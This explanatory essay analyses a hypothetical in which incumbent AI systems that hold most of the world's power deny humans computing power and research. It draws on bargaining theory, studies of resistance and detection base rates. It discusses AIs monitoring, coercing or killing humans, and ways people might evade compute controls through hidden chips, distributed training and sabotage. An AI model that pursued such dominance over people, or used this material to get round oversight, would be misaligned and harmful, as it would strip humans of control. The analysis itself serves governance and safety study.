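# Human resistance to AI-imposed limits on computing and research, and whether it leads to ever deeper control

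## What would it mean for AIs to deny people computing power and research?

Capability denial means keeping a group from the means of building something powerful. Governments have done this to one another for decades, first with nuclear materials and weapons technology and more recently with the specialised chips used to train artificial intelligence. In this scenario, AI systems would do it to people. One AI system, or many acting together, has gained most of the power in the world; these are the incumbent AIs. Humans live on, perhaps much as before, with their own towns, jobs, hospitals and governments. But the incumbents forbid them to build a rival AI, meaning a new human-made system that could threaten the incumbents, and withhold the computing power and research it would need.

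No AI has ever denied people computing power or research. What researchers know about how people respond to denial comes from cases where humans denied things to other humans, and these cases resemble denial by an AI much more closely in some respects than in others.

### Why AIs might want it

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained why an AI might deny people computing power and research. MIRI argues that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. People who have just built one superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at every mental task, could build another. People alone might be no match for the first, but a second superintelligence could be. An AI that wants to keep its position therefore has a reason to interfere with people even if it bears them no ill will.

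Soares gave this motive as one of several reasons why an indifferent AI would kill everyone, since he thought killing people would be easier than monitoring them. Readers of the post disputed how much either would matter to a powerful AI. He gave a low probability to a future in which humans survive "shackled forever to a low tech level". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the same institute, also mentions preventing competing AIs as a reason an AI might deliberately cause human extinction. The motive would therefore lead AIs to deny people computing power and research only if something also kept the AIs from killing everyone, such as a slight regard for the species that made them or some use for living people.

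Denying people computing power and research, unlike killing them, has to continue indefinitely. Living people go on learning, teaching their children and owning computers, so the denial has to hold every year and in every place where someone might try. It requires less control than conquest. A conqueror takes over the government, but incumbent AIs could leave parliaments and courts alone as long as nobody under them trained a large model. Unlike a thief or a tax collector, the incumbents need not want what they withhold, so they could destroy the chips. Much of what they would withhold does not exist yet, such as a training method nobody has found or a chip nobody has designed.

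In practice these distinctions would be hard to maintain, because enforcing the limits would mean entering buildings, reading files and punishing offenders. A power that can do this anywhere on Earth has already gone some way towards conquest.

### What the rules could look like

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a good idea of how much a serious ban has to cover. It proposes that human governments, led by the United States and China, stop anyone from building superintelligence. It does not describe rule by AIs, so it serves only as an example of such rules. Nobody has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will was missing.

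Hardware comes first because it is the easiest part to find. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of them, and only ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced ones. The draft measures computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, and would let anyone keep a cluster of up to sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, outside the monitored sites. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likens it to that of a well-funded university lab. Governments would have 120 days to move anything larger into declared facilities, where inspectors could use cameras, power readings and devices on the chips to check what the chips were doing. If the inspectors could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction.

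The draft sets limits on training in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in a training run. Developers need no approval below 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must submit their code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The draft forbids training above 10²⁴ operations, or above 10²³ for further training of existing models. Developers were already exceeding the 10²⁴ limit in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

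The limits on clusters and on training reinforce each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, the largest unsupervised cluster, need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a forbidden run would take them about a hundred weeks. Training faster would require linking more chips, which is what inspectors look for.

Limits on hardware would not stay effective for long without limits on research, because better training methods get more out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A limit on cluster size would have to fall just as fast to stay equally strict. At that rate, a limit of sixteen H100s would drop below one H100 in three years. Since MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, the limit would reach ordinary home computers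 within five years. Controls could therefore tighten without any resistance, so their growth alone would not show that people had provoked it.

To stop the slide, the draft would restrict research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of training across scattered small clusters, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing any research that is banned outright. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling would still be allowed.

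Enforcing a research ban means watching people. Officials might interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of whom are critical to the most advanced work, while people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI number in the millions or tens of millions. An agency could plausibly monitor 5,000 people, but monitoring ten million would be much harder. If a state or group outside the agreement kept pursuing superintelligence, the draft would permit sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks.

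The draft's obvious weakness as a model for AI-imposed denial is that its rules would bind the enforcers too. Neither the United States nor China could build superintelligence, each would inspect the other, and a member could leave on twelve months' notice. Scher and colleagues also name conditions for lifting the ban, including a years-long record of success in making AI safe. Incumbent AIs are what the rule forbids, so they would exempt themselves. They would also have little reason ever to lift the ban, because they would fear a rival AI that worked exactly as its human makers intended at least as much as one that did not. People might well resist such a one-sided ban even if they would tolerate one that applied to everyone.

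### Why the two sides might not settle

Both sides would lose something in a fight over such a ban, so it is not obvious why they would fight. The political scientist James Fearon asked the same question about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If war destroys part of what states are fighting over, why do they not agree beforehand on the division that the war would bring, and avoid the destruction?

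If control over the world's computing power is worth 1, for example, the AIs might have a 0.7 probability of winning a fight in which the winner takes everything and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The AIs can then expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a fight, and humans 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. These payoffs are the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. The AIs should refuse any share below 0.6, and humans should refuse any share below 0.2. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives the AIs between 0.6 and 0.8 to a fight.

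In Fearon's general form, if the AIs win with probability *p* and the costs of fighting are *c*ₐ for the AIs and *c*ₕ for humans, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*ₐ to *p* + *c*ₕ. Its width is the combined cost of fighting, so a deal acceptable to both sides exists whenever that cost is above zero and the parties can divide the prize finely enough. But if the AIs can make a single final offer, they will ask for 0.8 and get it, leaving humans with no more than they could have expected from a fight.

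The calculation assumes that both sides agree on the odds. Suppose humans put the AIs' chance of winning at only 0.4. They then expect 0.5 from a fight, while the AIs still insist on 0.6, so no split can satisfy both. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies the model to AI. He thinks such disagreement is likely because AI systems' abilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war of this kind to judge from.

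Parties who agree about all of this can still fail to reach a deal because of a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself now to terms it will want to break once it is stronger. Suppose the prize renews every year and is worth 1 in the first year, both sides value each later year at 0.9 times the year before, and the losses from a fight occur only once. A permanent split that gives the AIs 0.7 and humans 0.3 is then worth 3.0 to humans over all the years together. Fighting now would give humans a 30 per cent chance of having everything for good, which is worth 2.9 after subtracting their losses. The split is worth 7.0 to the AIs and a fight 6.9, so both sides should take the split.

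Now suppose the AIs grow stronger, so that from next year on they would win a fight with probability 0.9. Fighting then would be worth only 0.9 to humans, the equivalent of 0.09 a year, so the AIs can cut the human share from 0.3 to 0.09 and humans will submit. But humans can foresee this. A share of 0.3 this year and 0.09 in every later year totals 1.11, less than the 2.9 they can expect from fighting at once. Even if the AIs gave up the entire prize for the first year, the total would be only 1.81.

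Nobody in this example is malicious or misinformed. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, and it may never expect the stronger side to attack. Theorists had treated several kinds of war separately, but Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced them all to this mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Goldstein expects such shifts with AI because its abilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes in jumps, and it may come to speed up its own improvement.

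Humans cannot bind themselves either, which is a large part of why incumbent AIs would want to deny them computing power and research. Computing power is a source of future strength, much as high ground is in a war over territory. People who kept a large cluster could promise never to train a rival AI on it, but nothing would hold them to the promise once the rival was running. Fearon's example is Finland, which refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, largely because the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there. He adds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would make the odds of winning jump. A few extra chips would hardly do that, but a much more efficient training method might, which suggests that incumbent AIs would bargain more readily over hardware than over research.

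Powell also describes another way war can start, in which one side fights because deterring a threat forever would take more resources than trying to remove it. Denying people computing power and research also takes resources for as long as it continues. If it came to take enough of them, the incumbents would again have reason to consider killing people instead of restricting them.

Advanced AIs might be able to bind themselves where states cannot. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that constrain their own later conduct and let the other party verify those constraints. This would reassure humans only if they were able to check the constraints, and they might have to rely on the incumbent AIs' own tools to do so. Goldstein also limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power, reasoning that a vastly stronger party has little need to bargain.

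### The chain of claims

The fear is that denying people computing power and research would lead to ever deeper control. People would respond with evasion (secretly getting around the restriction) or open resistance (refusing or fighting it in plain view), and the incumbent AIs would then monitor and coerce them more. This would weaken people and make the next restriction easier to impose. In the one-year example, if added surveillance raised the AIs' chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8, the range of acceptable deals would move from 0.6–0.8 to 0.7–0.9, and the AIs could demand the difference without a fight. The process is a ratchet if control also stays at its new level when resistance dies down.

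The escalation can stop at any step. Most people might comply because they don't want to train large models. The incumbents might ignore evasion that had no chance of producing a rival. Or the new controls might not affect whatever people can still withhold from the AIs, in which case the next restriction would be as hard to impose as the one before.

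## How could people resist, and why would that widen monitoring?

Most people would probably comply. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher (2026) guessed that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, the effort spent on it would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Scher, who also helped to draft MIRI's treaty, expects people to fear prison, investors to withdraw and the work to become stigmatised. Scher calls the figure speculative, and fewer people might comply with a ban imposed by AIs, since people obey laws partly because they accept the government that makes them.

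Anyone who never meant to train a large model can comply with little effort. The incumbent AIs would have trouble recognising that compliance, though, because a group that obeys looks the same from outside as one that hides its work well.

### Quiet resistance

People who live under a much stronger power seldom confront it. In *Everyday Forms of Resistance* (1989), the political scientist James Scott described what they do instead, such as dragging their feet, feigning ignorance, deserting, poaching, smuggling and sabotage. He argued that people turn to these methods first wherever open defiance is impossible or deadly.

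One of Scott's cases is the Islamic tithe in Malaysia, a tax of a tenth of the harvest that provincial authorities took over in 1960. Farmers left fields off the register, declared less land than they worked, and delivered rice that was damp or mixed with straw and stones. In the local sample Scott examined, the state received less than a fifth of what the law required. Nobody rioted or petitioned. Scott wrote that the authorities faced "no organization to be banned", and they had no leaders to arrest.

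Resistance like this needs many participants, and neighbours who won't report them. It also works best when the thing people want is spread out. English landowners in the eighteenth century could guard a granary, but not a whole forest against everyone who wanted firewood or game, especially when local people would not testify against poachers.

Large data centres are few and conspicuous, but small clusters and home computers are widespread. People could keep undeclared or smuggled chips, spread work over many small machines, or carry on research in private without publishing it.

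Much research would fit on hardware of this size. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them had been developed with fewer than eight H100s. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 without supervision, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Turning the ideas into a rival AI is harder, because many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes more chips, which are easier to find. Resisters could avoid using a conspicuous building by spreading a large training run across small machines, but the machines would have to keep exchanging data, and the incumbents could look for that traffic.

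Private research also needs people who trust one another, and it leaves traces because researchers write down their ideas and results. Once AI programs can do most of the research, which Scher thinks likely, a hidden project would still need computing power but hardly any people who might reveal it. The people behind it would first have to get a capable program that the incumbents did not control.

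The comparison with peasants is weakest on how much evasion a ruler can tolerate. A state that collects only a fifth of a tax still has some revenue, and one missing sack of rice makes no difference to it. Incumbent AIs might tolerate a million failed experiments in people's homes, but a single success could create a rival. Malaysian officials also held back because the ruling party needed rural votes, but incumbent AIs would face no election.

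Rulers who face no elections have sometimes given way to resistance and sometimes not. In Hungary, peasants under-reported their land so widely that 1.3 million acres had vanished from the official records by 1954. The government then relaxed its demands, though it had already sent more than a fifth of the village population to prison or internment camps. When Soviet peasants hid, sold or destroyed their grain and livestock in 1929–30, Stalin decided to force all of them onto collective farms, which by Scott's conservative estimate killed ten million people. Stalin called the peasants' conduct sabotage, though he conceded that it was "quiet and outwardly harmless". Both governments wanted grain, so the peasants had something to withhold. Incumbent AIs would have no use for a hidden computing cluster, so hiding one would not pressure them to relax the ban.

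Hungarian peasants also had help from local officials, who went along with the false figures because a lower quota was easier to meet. In China, farm team leaders under-reported income because honest reports brought higher demands. A technician or inspector working for the incumbents might overlook a machine for similar reasons. A few such people in the right places would be enough to ensure that the incumbents saw only records that agreed with one another.

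But insiders can also inform on covert projects, and Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering would be the most effective ways to find them. One model is the whistleblower programme at the SEC, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Quiet resistance depends on neighbours keeping silent, so it would be weakest where many people thought the ban was right.

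Sabotaging the incumbents' sensors, chips or power supplies would require access and people willing to take the risk. The incumbents would see the damage, but they might not know who caused it or whether it was an accident. Sabotage alone would not give anyone a rival AI. At most it would give resisters more time, or disable monitoring for a while so that other work could go on unseen.

### Open resistance

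People could also resist openly, by publishing forbidden research, ignoring inspectors, marching or striking. Open resistance needs far more people than a hidden laboratory does, and the incumbents would see all of it.

The best-known evidence on whether nonviolent resistance works is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth. They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to topple a regime, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. They acknowledged that the data may overstate how often nonviolent campaigns succeed, because movements that a government crushes early are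 rarely recorded.

Nonviolent campaigns still succeed more often than violent ones, but success rates for both have fallen. Chenoweth (2020) extended the count to 2019 in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* and found that 51 per cent of finished nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of violent ones had succeeded. For campaigns since 2010, the figures were below 34 per cent and 8 per cent. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* page reports defeat in about 90 per cent of cases since 2010, but this covers only mass movements demanding democracy.

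Chenoweth attributed most of the decline to the movements themselves. Average participation at a campaign's peak fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organisers relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, and they recruited online, where governments could watch them. More than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from about a third, and violence tends to bring indiscriminate repression. Movements can still succeed despite surveillance. Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, points to recent youth-led protests that toppled governments in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Madagascar.

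How such campaigns win matters most for a ban imposed by AIs. Stephan and Chenoweth's main explanation is that a large, peaceful movement causes loyalty shifts, in which people the regime depends on stop obeying it. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on the crowd outside the presidential palace. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), some officers later explained that they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. Stephan and Chenoweth found that when regimes responded with violence, large-scale defections by security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success.

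Governments have since tried to prevent defections. They purge officers of doubtful loyalty, train the rest to resist such sympathies, and bring in outsiders, such as the troops Saudi Arabia supplied to Bahrain. Bahrain and Brunei are the two countries where movements failed after mobilising 3.5 per cent of the population, a level at which Chenoweth had found that governments almost always gave way. Harvard Magazine reports that Chenoweth now sees the decline in defections as an especially important reason why movements succeed less often.

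Machine enforcers would complete this trend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. The government cannot do too much harm to the population it recruits them from, and they can refuse its orders. Automating the police and the army weakens both restraints, because a government does not need to recruit drones from the population, and drones have no family ties that might lead them to refuse orders.

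*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that autonomous AI agents could undermine an authoritarian regime because machines cannot feel loyalty to a nation or a party. This is a reasonable worry for a human dictator who relies on machines he does not understand. It gives less hope to people living under incumbent AIs, whose enforcers might be copies of the incumbents. Even an enforcer that broke away would have no particular reason to side with the people resisting, although they might try to win the protection of a rival AI.

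Some defections could still help people resist AI control. Security forces defected in only about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In several of the 1989 revolutions in Europe, civilians and bureaucrats changed sides although the security forces did not. Incumbent AIs that still relied on human officials, engineers or repair crews could lose their support in the same way.

The success of a strike depends even more directly on whether the incumbents need people. When hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike in February 2020 to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, it shut all but three checkpoints. The government could not easily replace the workers during an epidemic. If machines could do the strikers' work, a strike would mostly hurt other humans.

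Campaigns against a worldwide power might also have no other state able to support them. Stephan and Chenoweth found that, against regimes that used violence, open support from another state more than tripled a campaign's chances of success.

### How a few evaders lead to monitoring of everyone

Strikers and marchers resist openly, but people who evade the limits hide what they do, so the incumbents would have to search for them among people who had done nothing wrong.

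Suppose 10 million groups use computers, from university departments to small firms, and 10 of them hide a forbidden project. The incumbents have a detector that catches 99 per cent of forbidden projects and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent groups. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent groups, so only about one flagged group in a thousand will be guilty.

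The detector in this example is very good, but it produces so many false alarms because the offence is so rare. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in a million for even half of the flagged groups to be guilty.

The incumbents could inspect every group the detector flags. That would mean searching about 10,000 innocent groups to find ten guilty ones, and they would have to keep doing it, since a new project could start at any time. If the detector ran every week and its errors were independent from week to week, it would flag about 5 per cent of innocent groups, or half a million, at least once a year.

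They could instead collect more data. A second test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the innocent groups it examined, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, would cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100. But it would need records to examine, such as a log of what each group's machines ran last month. Nobody can know in advance which groups the detector will flag, so all 10 million have to keep logs.

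Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify a research ban shows the same tendency. It includes records that inspectors can demand, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and automated classifiers that read what users ask AI models and what the models answer. Scher would aim many of these methods at organisations whose legitimate work comes close to the forbidden kind. But running an AI model takes relatively few chips, so the classifiers would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster. Scher and colleagues' treaty applies similar reasoning to hardware, since the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total.

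A third option is to ban more uses, so that violations are easier to see. For example, a ban on training any model would remove the need to judge whether each one is "dangerous". Enforcing it would only require a way to tell training from inference (running a finished model). Similarly, Scher considers letting chips run only models on an approved list, because testers cannot reliably rule out that an unfamiliar model could do forbidden research.

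Simple rules like these would turn many innocent people into offenders. If one group in a thousand went on doing something harmless that the incumbents had just banned, there would be about 10,000 real violations instead of 10. Some alarms that used to be false would now be correct, so the detector would appear to have improved. The incumbents would also have evidence of widespread defiance, although nobody had changed what they were doing. Scott describes the same thing happening in forests where villagers had gathered wood and grazed animals by custom. When the state redefined the land as property, their daily routine became poaching.

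### Why honest research looks suspicious

Many of the false alarms would come from groups whose work resembles forbidden research. A team improving a model that reads medical scans and a team improving a general-purpose AI may use the same chips and software and much of the same mathematics. An inspector can measure a chip's power draw and memory use to help identify what kind of computation is running, but can learn little from these measurements about its purpose. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task, because uranium enrichment needs specialised plants and materials, whereas the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres.

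Even researchers may not know whether their own work will turn out to be harmless. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in 2017 and demonstrated it mainly on translation. A rule that allowed narrow applications might well have allowed that project. Yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. They propose that researchers in sensitive fields register their plans in advance, but concede that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. A cautious enforcer would therefore have to restrict much work that would have proved harmless.

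People who meant to break the rules would also try to look ordinary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for the possibility that states would spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. People living under incumbent AIs would probably have much less to spend, but they too could learn what the detector looked for, so its 99 per cent success rate might not last.

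Hiding would then become suspicious in itself. Scott gives an example from eighteenth-century England, where poaching troubled large landowners so much that Parliament passed the Black Act. The Act made it a capital offence just to be in the woods in disguise, on the assumption that anyone in disguise was a poacher.

Groups that use computers have many innocent reasons to hide what they do. Hospitals protect their patients' records, companies protect their designs, and some people just dislike being watched. Suppose all 10 forbidden projects encrypt their work so that the incumbents cannot read it, and so do 1 per cent of the innocent groups, or about 100,000. Then only about one hidden group in 10,000 is guilty, even though guilty groups are a hundred times more likely to hide than innocent ones.

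The incumbents might punish hiding anyway, because it is much easier to prove than forbidden research. The draft treaty's rule about switching off chips whose use is unclear already comes close to this. Requiring researchers to register their plans would have a similar effect because, as Scher points out, avoiding registration would itself be a flagrant violation. An enforcer would then no longer need to show what an unregistered group was doing.

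### Better detectors could narrow the search

But if the detector's false-alarm rate fell to one in 10 million, it would flag about one innocent group along with the ten guilty ones, and the incumbents could leave everyone else alone. Better tools could also make broad bans unnecessary. Scher and colleagues expect that tamper-resistant controls built into chips would allow more safe uses with fewer inspections.

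Fewer inspections might not mean less surveillance, because even an accurate detector may have to read everyone's data. Scher proposes automated review that reports only violations. For example, an AI would screen a company's code and tell human inspectors if it contained a forbidden training method, without showing them the company's secrets. This protects privacy from human authorities, but incumbent AIs would be running the software themselves. To offer the same protection, they would need to build a reviewer whose contents even they could not see, and people would need a way to check that they had done so.

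Scher and colleagues' safeguards against authoritarian abuse have a similar gap. They propose multilateral controls, narrow legal powers and transparency, which work best when several parties can hold one another to the rules. Incumbent AIs that distrusted one another might partly restrain each other, but a single incumbent would not have that check.

A more promising way to limit surveillance is to watch only the places where hidden research would become dangerous. People with a small secret cluster might discover a better training method, but they would probably want a much larger cluster to make full use of it. Inspectors could therefore check large training runs for unfamiliar methods and leave small machines alone. Incumbents could then tolerate a great deal of private tinkering, but only while a rival AI still needed a large cluster. Each more efficient training method that people discovered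 in secret would shorten that period.

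## Why might each side read the other's precautions as threats?

Monitoring everyone to find a few hidden projects would frighten many people who have none. Some of them might take precautions, such as hiding a few chips, and the incumbent AIs could mistake this for a hidden project. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to be safe make the other side less safe.

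Private citizens seldom face the security dilemma, in which protecting oneself makes others less safe. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but criminals. States can rarely protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended. A cap on computing power is like that navy. Incumbents that could find and shut down any large cluster would be safer from a rival AI, but they could also shut down the computers that run a hospital or a parliament.

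### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis (1976) described how such fears can reinforce each other, in what became known as the spiral model. One side acts to protect itself, means no harm, and assumes that the other side knows this. The other side does not, so it becomes afraid and arms itself. Since the first side believes it has threatened nobody, it takes this response as proof that the other side was hostile all along, and it strengthens its defences again.

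Jervis found this reasoning in a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and added that any nation claiming to feel threatened should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. On that view, a Soviet complaint about NATO could only be evidence that the Soviets planned aggression. Incumbent AIs could likewise reason that a cap on computing power worries only people who mean to build a rival.

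If the spiral model is right, conciliation is safer than threats. According to *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout for a course on American foreign policy, the punishing side expects punishment to improve the other's behaviour. When the behaviour gets worse, the punisher decides the punishment was too mild and adds more. Two sides with only minor differences can end up at war this way.

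The deterrence model describes the opposite mistake. One side, hoping for goodwill, makes a concession to an opponent that wants far more than it has admitted. The opponent concludes that its threats worked and makes new demands. When the conceding side finally stands firm, the opponent no longer believes the warnings, goes too far and sets off a war. Under this model, the defender should prevent this by refusing to yield from the beginning.

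Jervis's example is Britain in the 1930s. The British were inclined to think Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with its position, but with Hitler in power it "helped destroy Europe".

Charles Glaser's *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992) lists the deterrence model's assumptions about the opponent: it is bent on expansion, shares few interests with the defender, knows that the defender does not want to expand, and treats concessions as weakness. Another assumption is that giving way on one issue damages the defender's credibility on others. Threats can work even where several of these assumptions are false, so an example of successful deterrence does not show that the whole model is right.

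### The same events under both models

Suppose the incumbent AIs cap private clusters at sixteen H100s, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Several thousand people with no plan to build anything buy extra chips and hide them, in case the AIs lower the cap or turn against them. The AIs find some of these chips and begin inspecting homes and laboratories.

If the spiral model is right, the inspections confirm the fears that led people to hide chips. More people then hide chips, the inspectors find more of them, and each discovery seems to justify the search. The AIs would do better to tolerate small private stocks, explain the purpose of the cap and reward people for keeping to it. Stockpilers, too, would be better off keeping their chips where the AIs could see them.

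The deterrence model applies if many of the stockpilers are lying about their plans and want to learn whether the AIs will enforce the cap. AIs that ignored the first few caches would encourage larger ones, until they discovered a project so advanced that they had to destroy it by force. The AIs would do better to inspect at once and punish every violation they found.

People can apply the deterrence model to the AIs as well. If the AIs intend to take everything eventually, accepting the cap only invites the next restriction, and people should resist while they still can. Each side may therefore see the other as an aggressor that yields only to firmness. If both are wrong, their firmness will produce the conflict that the spiral model predicts.

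Hidden chips followed by inspections would fit both models, and so would not show which one was right. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, wrote that behaviour alone rarely reveals whether a state is acting from greed or from fear. To tell, one would need to know how it would respond if others treated it differently. The AIs could find out by relaxing inspections and watching whether people hid fewer chips. A state that tests a rival this way risks its own safety, but incumbent AIs could limit that risk by trying it in a few towns first.

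The MIT handout gives four conditions for choosing between concessions and threats, and three of them favour leniency by the AIs. Threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, and people who stockpile out of fear don't see themselves as aggressors. Concessions set a narrower precedent when the other side's claim is legitimate, and most people would consider it legitimate to own a computer. Concessions are also safer towards a weak opponent, which is less likely to think it has frightened the stronger side into giving way.

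The fourth condition favours firmness, because concessions are dangerous when they give the other side resources that help it take more, and computing power is such a resource. For people deciding whether to yield to the AIs, the condition about strength also favours firmness, because a strong opponent is more likely to think that its threats have worked.

### Tragedies and blunders

A spiral can occur without any misunderstanding. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* classifies spirals by what the states in them know. In some, which come from the security dilemma itself, a state knows that its measures threaten others and will provoke them, but sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera calls this a tragedy because the state would avoid the harm if it could.

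The other two types are blunders. In one, a state expects threats to make others comply, but they grow more hostile instead. Van Evera gives Kaiser Wilhelm II as an example. In the other, a state harms an interest it did not know the other side had. In 1950 American forces advanced towards the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea, because the United States did not realise that China considered it vital to keep them away.

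Home inspections could lead to any of these. The AIs might know that searches terrify people but have no other way to find the chips. They might wrongly expect a few harsh punishments to stop people from hiding chips, an expectation that can be checked against the evidence on repression. Or they might see a seized computer as replaceable equipment, while its owner saw it as the last thing the AIs did not control. Learning more about people could help the AIs avoid the last two mistakes, but it would not give them a gentler way to search.

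Protective measures can also spread even when no one resists them. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every five years or so the army had found a new region to guard to protect "the gateways of India", and that the gateways kept getting further from India. Incumbents that inspected laboratories might likewise decide to watch chip dealers, then the dealers' suppliers, and then anyone who could repair a chip.

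Glaser found a different gap in both models. Neither covers an opponent that is both insecure and greedy, where greedy means wanting to expand for reasons other than safety. Firmness may restrain such an opponent's greed but make it more afraid, while concessions may calm its fear but encourage its greed. This mix of motives probably describes humanity better than either model does, since some people would want to overthrow the AIs, some would only want protection from them, and many would want both.

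Glaser also argued that a policy can change an opponent without changing anyone's mind, by shifting power between groups inside it. For example, if moderate researchers had promised that cooperation would keep the inspectors out, a raid on a university could make them lose influence to people who had always wanted to build a rival AI.

### What a hidden cache would prove

The MIT handout traces some spirals to human psychology. Leaders underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe circumstances forced it on them, and assume the other side knows this. AIs might not share these biases, but spirals can start without them. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) showed that an arms build-up can make even a rational opponent more afraid. If a state thinks its neighbour may already feel safe, it has to look for another reason for the build-up, such as greed.

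A rational observer will also learn nothing about a party's motives from an act that peaceful and hostile parties are equally likely to take. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, criticised Jervis's suggestion that states which cannot infer motives from weapons tend to assume the worst. If weapons give no evidence of motives, a state should not change its view of the other side.

The same reasoning shows how much the AIs should learn from finding hidden hardware. Suppose they initially see a 10 per cent chance that any given group is hostile, meaning that it wants to build a rival AI. Out of 1,000 groups, 100 would then be hostile and 900 peaceful. If all the hostile groups hide hardware, and so do 5 per cent of the peaceful ones, or 45, the AIs would find it in 145 groups, 100 of them hostile. Finding hidden hardware should therefore raise their suspicion of a group from 10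 to 69 per cent.

But if 80 per cent of the peaceful groups hide hardware because the cap has frightened them, 720 peaceful groups hide it along with the 100 hostile ones. Finding hidden hardware should then raise the AIs' estimate of the chance that a group is hostile only from 10 to about 12 per cent.

If the starting suspicion is *s* and a share *h* of peaceful groups hide hardware, the suspicion after a discovery is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*h*). In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky use the same formula for two parties in conflict, where *h* is the chance that one party's peaceful act looks hostile to the other.

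The failure of empathy that Jervis described amounts here to using too low a value for *h*. If AIs relied on a figure of 5 per cent from before the cap, when the true figure had risen to 80 per cent, they would be 69 per cent sure that a group was hostile when they should be 12 per cent sure. The cap itself would have caused the rise by frightening people into hiding chips. The more people it frightened into doing so, the less a hidden chip would prove, and the more an out-of-date estimate would mislead.

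Even if AIs correctly judged a group to be peaceful, they might keep inspecting it, because the group could change its mind or thieves could take its chips. If they feared what the hardware could do, they might confiscate it without thinking any worse of its owners, although the owners would probably find this hard to believe.

### When mistrust becomes permanent

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model addresses how much suspicion it takes to start a conflict. In its simplest version, two parties choose at the same time between a peaceful and a hostile act. Some parties are hostile by nature and always choose the hostile act. A normal party gets 1 if both acts are peaceful and 0 if both are hostile. If only one act is hostile, a normal party gets *g* (less than 1) for choosing the hostile act and loses *l* for choosing the peaceful one.

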